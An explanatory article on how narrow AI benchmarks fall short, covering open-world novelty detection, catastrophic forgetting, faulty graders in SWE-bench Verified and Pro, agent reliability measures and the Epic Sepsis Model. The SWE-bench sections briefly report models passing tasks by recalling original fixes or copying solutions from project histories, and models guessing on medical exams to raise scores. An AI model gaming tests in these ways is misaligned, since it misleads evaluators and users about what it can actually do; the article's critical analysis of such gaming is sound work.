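# Open-world and lifelong-learning benchmarks for AI, and what narrow benchmarks leave unaccounted for

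## Closed worlds, open worlds and learning after deployment

A benchmark is a standard set of tasks and a grading rule, used to score AI systems and compare them. Kapoor, Kirgis and colleagues (2026), in *Open-World Evaluations for Measuring Frontier AI Capabilities*, describe the most common form today as a large suite of automatically graded tasks. The builders of such a suite choose the tasks beforehand, so the score measures how a system copes with conditions they anticipated. Two other kinds of benchmark deal with change. In an open-world benchmark, testers alter something partway through without telling the system and measure whether it notices and recovers. In a lifelong-learning benchmark, they set one task after another and measure whether the system keeps its earlier abilities as it gains new ones.

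Suppose a hospital uses software to read chest X-rays. Its developers trained it on images that radiologists had labelled as healthy, tuberculosis or pneumonia, and it gives each new image one of those three labels. It did well on labelled images held back from training. Some months later, patients begin to arrive with a disease that is not in the training data. Similarly, *From Hume to Wuhan* reports that models for respiratory disease built before the pandemic could not identify COVID-19 because nobody had trained them to.

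### The closed-world assumption

The developers of that classifier relied on the closed-world assumption, which holds that everything a system meets in use belongs to kinds already represented in its design or training. For classifiers, *AI Autonomy* (Liu, Mazumder and colleagues, 2022) states this as the assumption that any class of object that appears in use must have appeared in training. For autonomous systems more generally, *Constraints on Theories of Open-World Learning* (Langley, 2022) divides it into two assumptions, that the environment will not change in important ways and that the system's expertise will stay accurate. A benchmark cannot reveal a breach of either if its test images come from the same list of diseases as its training images. *PEOS-Net*, a paper on tomato-leaf disease, makes this criticism of a field where accuracies above 95% are routine but almost all come from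 test sets without unfamiliar diseases.

The assumption also enters the arithmetic by which a classifier reports its confidence. Take a simple design that stores an average for each class and measures how far a new image lies from each average. A common formula turns the distances into probabilities:

p(c | x) = exp(−½ d(x, c)) / Σₖ exp(−½ d(x, k))

Here d(x, c) is the distance from image x to the average of class c, and the sum runs over all the known classes k. With two classes, an image at distances 1 and 3 gets a probability of 73% for the nearer one. An image at distances 100 and 110 resembles neither class, yet it gets 99%. Dividing by the sum makes the probabilities of the known classes add up to one, so they depend only on how the distances compare with each other, even when the image is far from every class. Bendale and Boult warn of this behaviour in *Towards Open World Recognition*.

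The survey *Learning and the Unknown* notes that a system can have high confidence in its answer even when the input is unknown. *OpenMIBOOD* (2025), a set of medical-imaging benchmarks, includes a classifier of surgical instruments whose average confidence in the label "Grasper" was 79% on familiar data and 94% on images from a dataset outside its training distribution. A hospital therefore cannot protect itself just by discarding low-confidence answers.

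How much this matters depends on how often unfamiliar cases arrive, and in medicine they may arrive daily. *Does Your Dermatology Classifier Know What It Doesn't Know?* (Roy, Ren and colleagues, 2021) used photographs of skin conditions from clinics in California and Hawaii. The 26 most common conditions accounted for about 80% of cases, and the rest were spread across hundreds of conditions, most of them too rare to learn individually. A classifier with only those 26 labels misclassifies every case in the remaining fifth, however well it scores on the 26.

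Developers can loosen the assumption by using broader categories. In *Deep learning for distinguishing normal versus abnormal chest radiographs*, Nabulsi, Sellergren and colleagues (2021) built a system that sorts X-rays only into normal and abnormal, since nobody can build a separate detector for every possible abnormality. They tested it on two diseases it had not seen in training, tuberculosis and COVID-19. Such a system can classify a new disease as abnormal but cannot identify it as new.

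### Four kinds of change

Several quite different changes can undo a deployed classifier, and different lines of research deal with them.

| Change | What happens to the X-ray reader | Who works on it |
|---|---|---|
| Gradual distribution shift | The patients grow older over several years, or the hospital adjusts its imaging routine; the diseases stay the same | Researchers on drift monitoring and retraining |
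| Inputs from unseen classes | Scans arrive of a disease for which the software has no label | Open-set recognition (rejecting such inputs) and open-world learning (also learning from them) |
| Sudden structural novelty | The rules connecting findings, actions and outcomes change overnight | Open-world learning |
| Planned sequence of new tasks | The developers add fractures this year and lung nodules the next, with labelled images for each | Lifelong learning |

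The terms for the first row vary in meaning between papers. *Considering the missing science of retraining and maintenance in medical artificial intelligence* uses "data drift" for any harmful mismatch between development and deployment data, whether due to the passage of time or a move to another hospital. *Automated Interpretation of Lung Sounds by Deep Learning in Children With Asthma* uses "drift" only for gradual change, and its example of "shift" is a widely used sepsis alarm that had to be switched off during the pandemic. *Empirical data drift detection experiments on real-world medical imaging data* instead treats the emergence of COVID-19 as natural drift.

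These usages conflict less than they seem to, because the kind of change depends on the system as well as on the world. COVID-19 can look much like other viral infections on an X-ray. For software whose job is to say "pneumonia", the pandemic altered the mix of images under an existing label. Software that has to name the infection met a class it had never seen. Liu and colleagues make the same observation about novelty in general, that it is relative to what a particular agent already knows. (An agent, here, is any system that perceives and acts in pursuit of a task.)

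Truly gradual shift is different because it leaves developers time to collect recent scans, retrain the model and issue a new version. But they have to notice the change first, and ordinary validation may not help. *Validation is not enough* argues that even a test at a second hospital, or on a later year's data, estimates performance only under conditions similar to those of the test.

Tests with unseen classes are easy to mistake for tests of unannounced novelty. *Overview of the CXR-LT 2026 Challenge* (Dong, Lin and colleagues, 2026) describes a competition that asked teams to recognise 30 known findings in chest X-rays and six more that the organisers had kept out of the training labels. The main score, mean average precision, is higher when a system ranks the images that contain a finding above those that do not. The winning team scored 0.585 on the known findings and 0.432 on the unseen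 ones. Performance fell by more than that gap suggests, because teams whose rankings were no better than chance scored about 0.06 on the known findings and 0.17 on the unseen ones. Dong and colleagues call the detection of rare, unseen conditions unresolved.

Even a perfect score would not have solved the hospital's problem, because the challenge never tested whether systems could notice a condition that the scoring did not name. It graded each of the six findings by name, and five of them had already been the unseen classes in the 2024 edition. A team could therefore build a system that used its general knowledge of the words "scoliosis" and "goitre" to look for those conditions.

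Structural novelty is harder to picture with an image classifier, because a classifier only labels what it receives. *Open-World Learning for Radically Autonomous Agents* (Langley, 2019) gives the example of an underwater vehicle built for shallow coastal water. It strays into a region where unfamiliar kelp fouls its propellers, currents pull it off course and chemical reactions near a volcanic vent degrade its batteries. Some of these are new objects, and others are new processes that change the effects of the vehicle's actions. The X-ray reader would face a comparable problem if it also decided which patients a doctor sees first and an outbreak made a mild-looking finding urgent. It might still label every image correctly but put the patients in the wrong order.

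In a planned sequence of tasks, by contrast, the engineers know that a new task is coming and supply the data for it.

### Open-world learning

Research on the second and third kinds of change began in computer vision. In *Towards Open Set Recognition*, Scheirer, Rocha and colleagues (2013) observed that almost all recognition experiments had been "closed set", with every test class known at training time. They proposed "open set" recognition, in which unknown classes may appear during testing. Bendale and Boult (2015) extended this to open-world recognition, in which the system labels unfamiliar inputs as unknown, people collect and name the unknowns, and the system adds the new classes without retraining from scratch. In *A Review of Open-World Learning and Steps Toward Open-World Learning Without Labels*, Jafarzadeh, Dhamija and colleagues (2020) tried to remove the need for people by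 having the system group its unknowns and wait until a group is large and coherent enough to learn from.

Langley's 2020 paper, published at a conference of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, extended the idea from images to agents that act in physical environments. It drew on the Science of Artificial Intelligence and Learning for Open-world Novelty (SAIL-ON), a programme of the US Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA) that Langley later credited with introducing the problem. DARPA's *SAIL-ON* page contrasts the fixed rules of Go and chess with the surprise moves, changing weather and unfamiliar terrain that troops face. The programme ran from 2019 to 2023 and ended with a scheme of eight types of novelty.

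*Introduction to open-world AI* (Holder, Langley and colleagues, 2025), co-written by Ted Senator of DARPA, gives the fullest statement of what the field now means by the term. It requires an agent to detect, characterise and accommodate novelty, which it defines as a change that violates an explicit or implicit assumption of the system or its designers.

Detection means realising that something has changed. For the X-ray reader, one method follows directly from the trouble with probabilities described above: keep the distances. Liu and colleagues define the novelty of an image as its distance from the nearest known class,

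novelty(x) = minᵢ distance(x, class i),

and count the image as novel if this reaches a threshold γ. The whole difficulty then moves into γ. A low threshold sends ordinary pneumonia cases to the radiologist as suspected new diseases, and a high one lets the new disease through as pneumonia. Bendale and Boult prove that, for suitable scoring functions, some threshold removes the risk of labelling things far from the training data, but they add that a classifier so strict may hardly recognise fresh examples of the classes it knows.

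Characterising the novelty means working out what kind of change it is. A strange X-ray may show a new disease, an unfamiliar implant, or a knee X-ray sent to the wrong queue. Liu and colleagues hold that a system must do this before it adapts, because each kind of change calls for a different response, and sometimes the right response is to do nothing. Characterisation also requires a lot of background knowledge, which a classifier with three labels does not have.

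Accommodation, the last step, is the recovery of performance on the task. Roy and colleagues suggest that a skin classifier could abstain when it detects an unfamiliar condition and defer to a clinician. This is a sensible safeguard but not accommodation, because the classifier handles the condition no better the next time. *Deep-Precognitive Diagnosis* describes an X-ray model that does reach this step by creating a class for a new disease when it detects one and assigning later cases to that class.

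Holder and colleagues set conditions that most of this medical work does not meet. The change must be sudden and unannounced, and it must make the agent perform worse. The agent must then recover without help from developers, with limited time and limited experience of the new situation. Langley adds that the change should be fairly stable, so that the agent has something lasting to learn. If the vendor of the X-ray reader hears of the new disease, spends three months gathering labelled scans and ships an update, the hospital gets a better product, but not through open-world learning. Holder and colleagues make the same point about self-driving cars, whose makers pool data from many vehicles, retrain the model and send out a new version.

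Unannounced novelty has to be unknown to the designers as well as to the system. *Deep-Precognitive Diagnosis* used SARS, MERS and COVID-19 as its unseen diseases, on the assumption that a future pandemic would come from another coronavirus that affects the lungs and shows on an X-ray. When the same people choose the novelty and build the detector, they have anticipated it. Holder and colleagues think this was a common fault in earlier experiments. SAIL-ON put a firewall between the teams that designed agents and the teams that tested them.

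### Lifelong learning and catastrophic forgetting

Lifelong learning, also called continual learning, concerns a learner that has already mastered some tasks and now receives a new one. Liu and colleagues say the learner should keep what it learned before and use that knowledge to learn the new task faster or better. Benchmarks in this field therefore measure retention and transfer.

The main obstacle to retention is catastrophic forgetting. A neural network stores everything it has learned in one shared set of numerical weights. Training on a new task adjusts those weights to fit the new examples, and nothing in the procedure protects the values the old tasks depended on. If the vendor trained the X-ray reader further on scans of the new disease alone, the reader might learn that disease well but abruptly lose much of its ability to recognise tuberculosis. The usual remedies are to mix old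 examples in with the new ones or to penalise large changes to the weights that mattered for the old tasks.

In most of this research, engineers choose the next task and provide its training data, which Liu and colleagues consider the approach's main limitation. A system can therefore do very well at lifelong learning without having to detect that anything is new. Conversely, an agent may adapt to a new disease within a day but forget what it had learned about tuberculosis. Liu and colleagues also cite a proof linking the two abilities: a classifier that learns new classes in sequence can perform well only if it is also good at detecting inputs from outside the classes it knows.

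### The second sense of "open-world"

Since 2026, "open-world" has also had another meaning. Kapoor and colleagues use "open-world evaluation" for a test in which an AI agent attempts a long, messy, real-world task once or a few times, and people judge the result largely by reading the record of what the agent did. In their first test, an agent built a simple iPhone app and published it in Apple's App Store. They hope to gain construct validity (the degree to which a test measures what it is meant to measure) and accept that nobody can repeat the test exactly.

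Kapoor and colleagues classify evaluations by five features: whether the setting is live, how long and complex the task is, how few tasks there are, whether people may step in, and whether the judgement rests on close reading or on a single score. None of the five concerns a change in the world or anything the agent learns from it. An agent could therefore publish an app in the App Store without meeting any novelty in Holder and colleagues' sense. A SAIL-ON agent could meet such novelty entirely within a simulator, for example when the rules of Monopoly suddenly change. The two senses of "open world" also have opposite implications for human help. Kapoor and colleagues let people clear away obstacles unrelated to the ability under test, such as a CAPTCHA, because they want to know the most an agent can do, whereas open-world learning tests whether the agent can get past unexpected obstacles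 itself.

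## How a fixed benchmark produces a score, and where the score stops describing deployment

A static benchmark uses the same tasks and grading every time. Its builders decide which kinds of task to include, collect cases of each kind and write a grader that marks every answer right or wrong. Whoever runs the test averages the marks into one number and ranks systems by it. Each of these steps loses information about real use, and doing one step well does not fix problems in another. For example, a benchmark with excellent cases can still have a bad grader.

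### Choosing the tasks

A benchmark is usually named after an ability, such as language understanding, but it consists of a finite list of tasks. Its construct validity depends on how well the list represents the ability. Raji, Bender and colleagues argue in *AI and the Everything in the Whole Wide World Benchmark* (2021) that some of the most influential benchmarks represent the named ability poorly. One of their two cases is GLUE (General Language Understanding Evaluation), a suite of English text tasks. Its creators gathered 30 proposals through an informal survey of colleagues, then dropped most of them, largely for practical reasons such as licensing, awkward data formats or too little room for systems to improve. They did not derive the remaining eight or nine tasks from a theory of language understanding. In every task, the system classifies single sentences or pairs of sentences,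 and the tasks do not systematically cover the linguistic skills that understanding requires, such as handling negation.

The other case is ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. Its categories come from WordNet, a database of English words that researchers in another field had built for another purpose. In the 2011 version, 45% of the images came from the United States and about 1% each from China and India. A model could do very well on ImageNet and still be poor at recognising a wedding or a jar of spice in most of the world.

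Raji and colleagues do not think that adding tasks would solve this. Their title comes from a children's book about a museum said to hold everything in the whole wide world, where the door marked "Everything Else" leads outside. They object to claims of generality, such as Microsoft's 2021 statement that beating the human score on SuperGLUE, a harder successor to GLUE, was a milestone toward general AI. Most of their criticism does not apply to a benchmark for a concrete, well-described job, such as that of the X-ray reader in the previous section. Even there, a vendor who advertises software that "reads chest X-rays" claims more than a test with three labels can support.

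### Sampling the cases

Builders next collect examples of each task and set some aside for testing. The test examples normally come from the same source as the training examples, so any accidental pattern in one set is likely to be in the other. Stanford HAI's *Better Benchmarks for Safety-Critical AI Applications* (2025) describes a dataset of lung images in which many of the patients with a collapsed lung already had a chest tube, which doctors insert as treatment after the diagnosis. A model trained on these images learned to use the tube as a sign of a collapsed lung.

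Suppose a test has 100 images of healthy lungs without tubes and 100 of collapsed lungs, 80 of them with tubes. A model that looks only for tubes would get 180 of the 200 images right, or 90%. In an emergency department, where nobody has treated the patients yet, the same model would miss every collapsed lung.

Several benchmarks try to address this by testing on images from somewhere else. In many of them, models that do better on familiar data also do better on unfamiliar data, a pattern known as "accuracy on the line." Some take this as evidence that ordinary training on large datasets is enough. Olawale Salaudeen and Sanmi Koyejo, whose work Stanford HAI describes, argue instead that many of these benchmarks are misspecified, meaning that a model can use every correlation in its training data and still do well under the changed conditions. For example, if the second hospital also tends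 to X-ray patients after inserting the tube, the shortcut works there too, and using it raises the model's score. Many of the datasets they examined in DomainBed and WILDS, two widely used suites for testing models under changed conditions, show accuracy on the line and are therefore misspecified.

A better test would include cases where the shortcut misleads. *An Empirical Framework for Domain Generalization in Clinical Settings* (2021) reports such experiments, using an artificial correlation that held in training and reversed in the test. When the correlation was extreme, models with standard training did worse than chance. Models trained with methods designed for changed conditions did better, but still far worse than a model that ignored the correlation. The conditions were deliberately severe, so the results show how badly a model can fail after a good test result, but not how often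 this would happen in a hospital.

Sampling can also leave out whole classes. Take a classifier that is 95% accurate on the classes it knows and cannot reject anything else. If 10% of the inputs it meets in use belong to unknown classes, it gets all of those wrong, and

accuracy in use ≤ (1 − 0.10) × 0.95 = 0.855.

Out of 1,000 patients, 900 have conditions the classifier knows, and it labels 855 of them correctly. It mislabels the other 45 and all 100 patients with unknown conditions, so it makes 145 errors, while the hospital would expect 50 from the benchmark score. Its 85.5% accuracy is an upper limit because accuracy on the known classes may also fall, for instance if the hospital uses a different scanner. About a fifth of the skin cases that Roy and colleagues counted lay outside the 26 common conditions, and at that rate the limit would be 76%.

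The benchmark score is 95% whether the unknown share at the hospital is zero, a tenth or a third. A larger test set containing only the same classes would estimate the 95% more precisely, but it would not measure the unknown share. The hospital can learn that share only by looking at its own patients.

### Writing the grader

Grading is much harder when the answer is a piece of software, as in the SWE-bench family of coding tests, than when it is one of three labels. The original SWE-bench, from 2023, takes its tasks from twelve open-source Python projects. A model receives a description of a problem that someone reported and the code as it stood before the fix, and writes a change to the code (a patch). The grader then runs two sets of tests that the model has not seen. One set fails on the old code and should pass once the problem is fixed; the other checks that nothing else has broken.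 The model gets credit only if every test passes.

The grader therefore treats "passes these tests" as equivalent to "fixes this problem", and the two can come apart in either direction. Engineers working with OpenAI had tried to prevent this in 2024. They reviewed 1,699 tasks, three experts to each, and kept 500 as SWE-bench Verified. In February 2026, OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) reported a new audit of 138 of those tasks, which OpenAI's o3 model had not solved consistently in 64 attempts. At least six engineers reviewed each. They found serious faults in 59.4% of the 138:

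| Fault | Share of the 138 audited tasks |
|---|---|
| Tests demand details of implementation that a correct fix need not have | 35.5% |
| Tests check for functions that the problem description omits | 18.8% |
| Other faults | 5.1% |

In one task, the tests import a function called `get_annotation`, which isn't named in the problem description, so a programmer who fixed the problem with a function of any other name would fail. In another, the original patch fixed three problems and the tests check all three, but the task describes only one.

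Epoch AI, a research group that runs benchmarks, estimated that only 5% to 10% of the tasks in SWE-bench Verified are flawed. OpenAI's audit implies a higher share, because the 59.4% of audited tasks found to be flawed comes to about 82 tasks, or 16% of the full 500 even if every unaudited task is sound. A programmer who solved everything except those 82 would score about 84%. The best models had reached 80.9%, so there was little room left for a higher score to reflect better programming.

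The same audit found that memorised answers can raise scores, whereas unfair tests lower them. Because the projects are public, their code and past fixes are likely to be in the models' training data. OpenAI probed one of its own models, one from Anthropic and one from Google, and all three could reproduce the original fix or the exact wording of the problem for some tasks. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 had also solved 31 tasks that the company considered almost impossible to solve from the description alone. In one of them, the tests require a parameter that the description does not clearly ask for, and the model's written reasoning included a recollection of the release that introduced it. The same task can therefore lower or raise a score, depending on what the model has seen. OpenAI is not a neutral judge, because the benchmark ranks its own products, but the tasks are public and anyone can check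 its examples.

OpenAI then recommended that developers move to SWE-bench Pro, which has 731 public tasks. Later in the year it audited that benchmark too, and withdrew the recommendation. *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* describes an automated filter that flagged 286 tasks, followed by two separate reviews. In one, AI agents reviewed tasks and a researcher made the final judgement; they found 200 broken (27.4% of the benchmark). In the other, human engineers, five to a task, found 249 broken (34.1%). The faults included unfair tests, vague or misleading instructions, and tests so thin that incomplete fixes could pass. The engineers named thin tests as the main fault in 9.4% of the benchmark.

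Pass rates on SWE-bench Pro had meanwhile risen from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. Even by the audit's lower count of broken tasks, only 531 of the 731 tasks are sound. A model with a pass rate of 80.3% passes about 587, so at least 56 of its passes must come from broken tasks. Tests that check too little would explain some of these passes. Others may come from lucky guesses at hidden requirements, or from answers the model had found or remembered. The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken* reports that Artificial Analysis, a company that ranks models, had already dropped the benchmark because some models copied solutions from the projects' histories.

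A grader without any of these faults would still apply a lower standard than a software project's maintainers. METR (2026), a research organisation that measures the abilities of AI agents, asked four maintainers from three of the SWE-bench Verified projects to review 296 patches by AI models. The maintainers, who did not know who or what had written each patch, also reviewed 47 of the original human patches as a control. They approved only 68% of these, although the projects had accepted all of them. METR used this rate as a measure of reviewer disagreement and divided the models' approval rates by it, so a raw rate of 34% counts as 50%.

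After that adjustment, maintainers would still have rejected roughly half of the patches that passed the tests. The models' scores were about 24 percentage points lower when maintainers judged the patches than when the automatic grader did. Some rejected patches were untidy or ignored the project's conventions, while others broke unrelated code or failed to fix the problem.

METR warns against reading this as a limit on what the models can do. The models had only one attempt, while a human programmer normally gets a reviewer's comments and tries again. The newest model in the study was Claude Sonnet 4.5, from 2025, and later ones may do better. METR also found signs that the maintainers' approval rate was rising more slowly than the benchmark score. The difference shrank and was no longer statistically significant when METR counted only the models that had been the best of their time.

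METR's maintainers also reviewed a few patches that had failed the tests, covering 27 problems, and found a valid patch wrongly rejected in only one problem. OpenAI's figure of 59.4% is much higher, but OpenAI had selected tasks that a strong model kept failing, where unfair tests are bound to be common. Wrong rejections can be rare across a benchmark and still account for many of the failures that remain once models have solved the easier tasks.

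### Averaging and ranking

The benchmark then combines the marks on individual cases into one percentage. Raji and colleagues quote Kiri Wagstaff's 2012 objection that 80% accuracy may be good enough for sorting irises, but deciding whether a wild mushroom is safe to eat requires 99% or more. Averaging accuracies across such tasks produces a number with no clear meaning.

Even on a single set of tasks, the average conceals whether failures are predictable. Suppose two agents each attempt ten tasks five times. The first solves six of the tasks every time and fails the other four every time. The second solves each task in three attempts out of five. Both are 60% accurate, but a user can learn which jobs to give the first agent and has no such option with the second. Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, measure this difference with

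C = (1/T) Σₜ (2pₜ − 1)²,

where T is the number of tasks and pₜ is the share of attempts at task t that succeed. A task that an agent always solves or always fails contributes 1, and one it solves half the time contributes 0. The first agent gets C = 1 and the second gets 0.04.

This is one of twelve measures in their study. They tested 15 models, released between early 2024 and mid-2026, on GAIA, a general assistant benchmark, and τ-bench, a simulated customer-service benchmark. Each model attempted every task five times. The researchers also introduced disturbances by rewording the instructions, making tools fail at random and changing data formats. They asked the agents how confident they were in their answers. Their overall reliability score is the average of consistency between attempts, robustness to those disturbances, and predictability, meaning how well an agent's stated confidence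 matches its results. They report safety separately because a rare disaster can go unnoticed in an average.

Over those two years accuracy rose quickly but reliability improved only a little, with moderate gains on τ-bench and barely visible ones on GAIA. Agents that could solve a task often failed it on another attempt, and many did worse when the same request was reworded. The newer models' confidence matched their success rate better on average, but on GAIA they had become no better at identifying which particular answers were wrong. Users need that information to decide what to double-check.

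Two benchmarks with one harness each provide limited evidence about agents in general. The slow rise may also be partly due to the measures, because most models already handled tool failures and format changes so well that their scores had little room to grow. But that cannot explain the inconsistency between attempts, since consistency scores remained far below the maximum.

Rabanser and colleagues used only 26 of the 50 airline tasks in τ-bench because an earlier check had found errors in the other 24. On the full set, the agents looked less predictable, because an agent that is confident and correct appears overconfident when the answer key is wrong. Grading errors can therefore distort even the measures that researchers introduce to supplement a benchmark's score.

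Ranking adds a further assumption, that whatever the test leaves out affects all the systems equally. Return to the classifier with 95% accuracy and no means of rejecting unknown classes, and compare it with a rival that is 92% accurate on known classes and correctly flags 80% of unknown ones. The benchmark puts the first ahead by three points. With 10% of inputs from unknown classes, and a correct flag counted as a success, the rival's accuracy is

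0.90 × 0.92 + 0.10 × 0.80 = 0.908,

against at most 0.855 for the benchmark's winner. The rival is the better choice whenever unknown classes make up more than about 3.6% of inputs. A developer who wants to lead the ranking has no reason to build it, since the ability to reject unknown inputs earns nothing and may cost a few points.

### Scores that are too high and too low

Kapoor and colleagues argue that a benchmark can overstate and understate ability at the same time. It can overstate ability because automatic grading requires an exact definition of success, and a developer can train a model to meet that definition. In reinforcement learning, a model makes many attempts and a program rewards the successful ones, so training requires much the same components as a benchmark. Harbor, a leading platform for evaluating agents, is also a platform for training them. Keeping the test tasks secret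 gives only partial protection if the training tasks closely resemble them.

Training on benchmark-like tasks may produce real skill, and Kapoor and colleagues accept that rising scores can reflect real gains. They object that the score cannot separate those gains from skill at the test. In multiple-choice medical exams, for example, a model raises its score by always guessing when it does not know the answer, but doing the same is harmful in a system that advises doctors.

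Scores can also understate what an agent can do, for more practical reasons. Anthropic spent about $20,000 on an experiment in which agents wrote a C compiler, a program that translates code into machine instructions. Nobody can afford hundreds of tasks at that price, so benchmark builders set short tasks and small budgets, and an agent that would have succeeded with more time is counted as failing. An agent may also fail because a website shows it a CAPTCHA, a puzzle meant to keep out automated visitors, or because it has made too many requests in an hour. A person could clear the obstacle in seconds, but no one can monitor hundreds of tasks to do so.

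A CAPTCHA that blocks an agent makes the score too low for some purposes but not for others. Kapoor and colleagues want early warning of new abilities, so they treat such failures as noise. A company that plans to let an agent work unattended on the live web should count them, because its agent will meet the same CAPTCHAs. Testing with unlimited time and money can reveal an agent's best performance, which helps with early warning, but it overstates what a customer with an ordinary budget will get. These two errors, one lowering the score and the other raising it, do not reliably cancel out. They affect different tasks by unknown amounts, so a reader who sees a score of 60% cannot tell whether to revise it up or down.

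### The case for fixed benchmarks

Static benchmarks help researchers compare methods and coordinate their work. Before the FERET programme began testing face recognition in 1993, few algorithms had been run on a common set of images, and the US standards institute later wrote that there had been no way to make informed comparisons. Speech recognition and machine translation had changed in a similar way in the 1980s. With DARPA funding, researchers in those fields adopted what became known as the Common Task Framework, in which competitors work on the same task with public training data and a referee scores their entries. Raji and colleagues, who recount this history, describe how researchers went from new results twice a year to an evaluation every hour. The statistician David Donoho has called such shared tasks the "secret sauce" of machine learning's success.

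Anyone with the test set and the grader can also easily rerun a developer's evaluation to check the score. The Center for AI Safety's *Evaluating AI Progress on SWE-Bench Pro* describes running every model with the same setup so that the comparison is fair. Kapoor and colleagues concede that open-world evaluations cannot rank agents in this way, because the variation between runs can exceed the difference between agents.

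This defence holds well for the question the Common Task Framework was meant to answer, whether one method beats another at a stated task. It is strongest where the task closely matches the practical job, as in transcribing speech, and weaker when conditions change. Where accuracy on the line holds, the better model on the benchmark will usually be better elsewhere too. That relationship fails when a shortcut's link to the correct answer reverses, and the models' ranking can flip when unknown classes appear. A uniform setup also does not fix faults in the tasks themselves. CAIS could treat every model identically and still be using a benchmark in which about 30% of the tasks were broken, by OpenAI's later estimate.

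The defence gives much less support to absolute claims. A model that scores 80% on SWE-bench Verified cannot be expected to resolve 80% of the problems in a company's code, and METR's measurements give one reason why. METR still regards benchmark scores as one useful piece of evidence and as suitable for comparing models.

Repairing a benchmark is harder than finding its faults. Many faults become visible only when a more capable model uses a shortcut the builders did not foresee. If the builders then correct the tasks, they must rerun all the older models or lose the comparison over time that made the benchmark valuable. Because the tasks in τ-bench and SWE-bench were public, outsiders could find their errors, but models could also learn the answers. OpenAI now favours tasks that experts write privately and people grade by hand. This reduces the risk of memorised answers, but it costs more,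 and outsiders cannot audit the tasks.

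## What accountability needs from a test, and what a narrow score leaves out

The developer or user of an AI system is accountable for it when others can demand an explanation of its behaviour, judge that explanation and impose consequences. Suppose the X-ray reader labels a patient who has tuberculosis as healthy, and the patient goes home untreated. An investigator would have to establish what the vendor claimed the software was fit to do, whether anyone should have foreseen this failure, whose decisions led to it, and whether the fix works. Benchmark scores help answer all four questions, but they help much more with some than with others.

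### Claims of fitness

A hospital weighing a vendor's claim needs to know how often the software fails on patients like its own, what each kind of failure costs, and what its staff will do with the output. A narrow score gives average performance on the test cases. Hutchinson, Rostamzadeh and colleagues (2022), in *Evaluation Gaps in Machine Learning Practice*, distinguish evaluations that compare learning methods from evaluations that predict what a model will do in a particular setting. They identify six assumptions that a reader has to make to treat accuracy as a measure of fitness:

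| Assumption | What it would leave out for the X-ray reader |
|---|---|
| Only the direct consequences of using the model matter | How the vendor obtained the images, and whether patients consented |
| Evaluators can judge the model apart from its surroundings | Whether radiologists check its labels or come to rely on them |
| The input stops mattering once the model has made its prediction | Whether the errors fall mostly on one group of patients |
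| One number can express every benefit and harm | Harms with no common scale, such as a late diagnosis and a loss of privacy |
| All errors are equally bad | The difference between missing tuberculosis and raising a false alarm |
| The test data resemble the data in use | New diseases, different scanners, an older population |

More sophisticated tests usually drop only one or two of these six assumptions. Some robustness tests, for example, drop the assumption that the test data resemble the data in use but keep the other five. A benchmark with unannounced novelty could easily do the same.

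Hutchinson and colleagues also sampled 200 papers from leading conferences on language, vision and medical imaging. Of the 195 that evaluated a model, 175 used test data from the same distribution as the training data, 53 used other data (some did both), and only 26 gave error bars. The sample does not show how companies test products, but a company that borrowed the research community's habits would be copying these practices.

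The Epic Sepsis Model is a well-documented case of a performance claim that did not hold up elsewhere. Sepsis is a life-threatening reaction to infection, and early treatment saves lives. Epic Systems, which makes electronic health record software, released the model in 2018 to estimate each patient's risk of sepsis, and hundreds of US hospitals adopted it. In *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, Wong, Otles and colleagues (2021) tested it on 38,455 hospital stays at the University of Michigan, 7% of which involved sepsis. They measured its area under the curve (AUC), the chance that a randomly chosen patient with sepsis gets a higher score than one without it. Guessing gives an AUC of 0.5. The model's was 0.63, substantially worse than Epic had reported. Jercich reported in *Research suggests Epic Sepsis Model is lacking in predictive power*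 that the model missed two-thirds of the sepsis patients and often raised false alarms.

Epic disputed the study. In University of Michigan IHPI's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*, one of the researchers said that Epic's own analysis was not wrong, but that its definition of sepsis, based on billing codes, was too imprecise to matter to hospitals or patients. The two evaluations of the model had therefore measured different things under the name of sepsis. Results elsewhere also varied widely. *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* reports AUCs from 0.47 to 0.83 in external validations.

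Epic released a second version in 2022. *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Currey and colleagues, 2026) evaluated it on 227,091 patient encounters at four US health systems. It did better than the first version at all four, and this time Epic's own AUCs (0.83 to 0.86) were close to the independent ones. But a hospital also has to choose an alarm threshold, which an AUC does not specify. To compare the sites, the researchers set each site's threshold so that the alarm caught 60% of the sepsis cases they analysed.

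| Health system | AUC | Patients with sepsis | Alarm threshold (0 to 100) | Flagged patients who developed sepsis |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| University of Michigan | 0.82 | 4.1% | 14 | 13% |
| Oregon Health & Science University | 0.85 | 6.4% | 29 | 26% |
| Emory Healthcare | 0.90 | 3.5% | 37 | 25% |
| MetroHealth | 0.92 | 1.8% | 35 | 20% |

MetroHealth had the highest AUC, yet its alarms were right less often than Oregon's. The reason is that sepsis was rarer there. If s is the share of sepsis cases that the alarm catches, f the share of other patients for whom it goes off wrongly, and π the share of patients who develop sepsis, then

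share of alarms that are right = sπ / (sπ + f(1 − π)).

Among 1,000 patients at MetroHealth, 18 develop sepsis and the alarm catches about 11 of them. It also goes off for 4% of the other 982, or about 39 people, so only about one flagged patient in five has sepsis. In Oregon, 64 patients in 1,000 develop sepsis. The alarm catches 38 of them and raises 112 false alarms, so about one flagged patient in four has sepsis. Accuracy would be even less informative than the AUC, because software that never raised an alarm at MetroHealth would be 98.2% accurate.

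The 60% also doesn't cover every sepsis case. The model cannot give reliable scores in a patient's first hour without a blood count, so the researchers followed Epic's advice and excluded patients who met the criteria for sepsis by then. This removed 30% of sepsis cases at Michigan. The alarm caught 60% of the remaining 70%, or about 42% of the total.

### Foreseeable failures

Developers bear more blame for a failure they could have foreseen. To judge whether they could have, an investigator needs a dated record of the hazards the developer considered, the ones it left out and why, and any warnings from earlier use. A benchmark's task list provides a little of this, since it shows what the benchmark's builders had thought of by a certain date, but the score gives no information about hazards outside the list.

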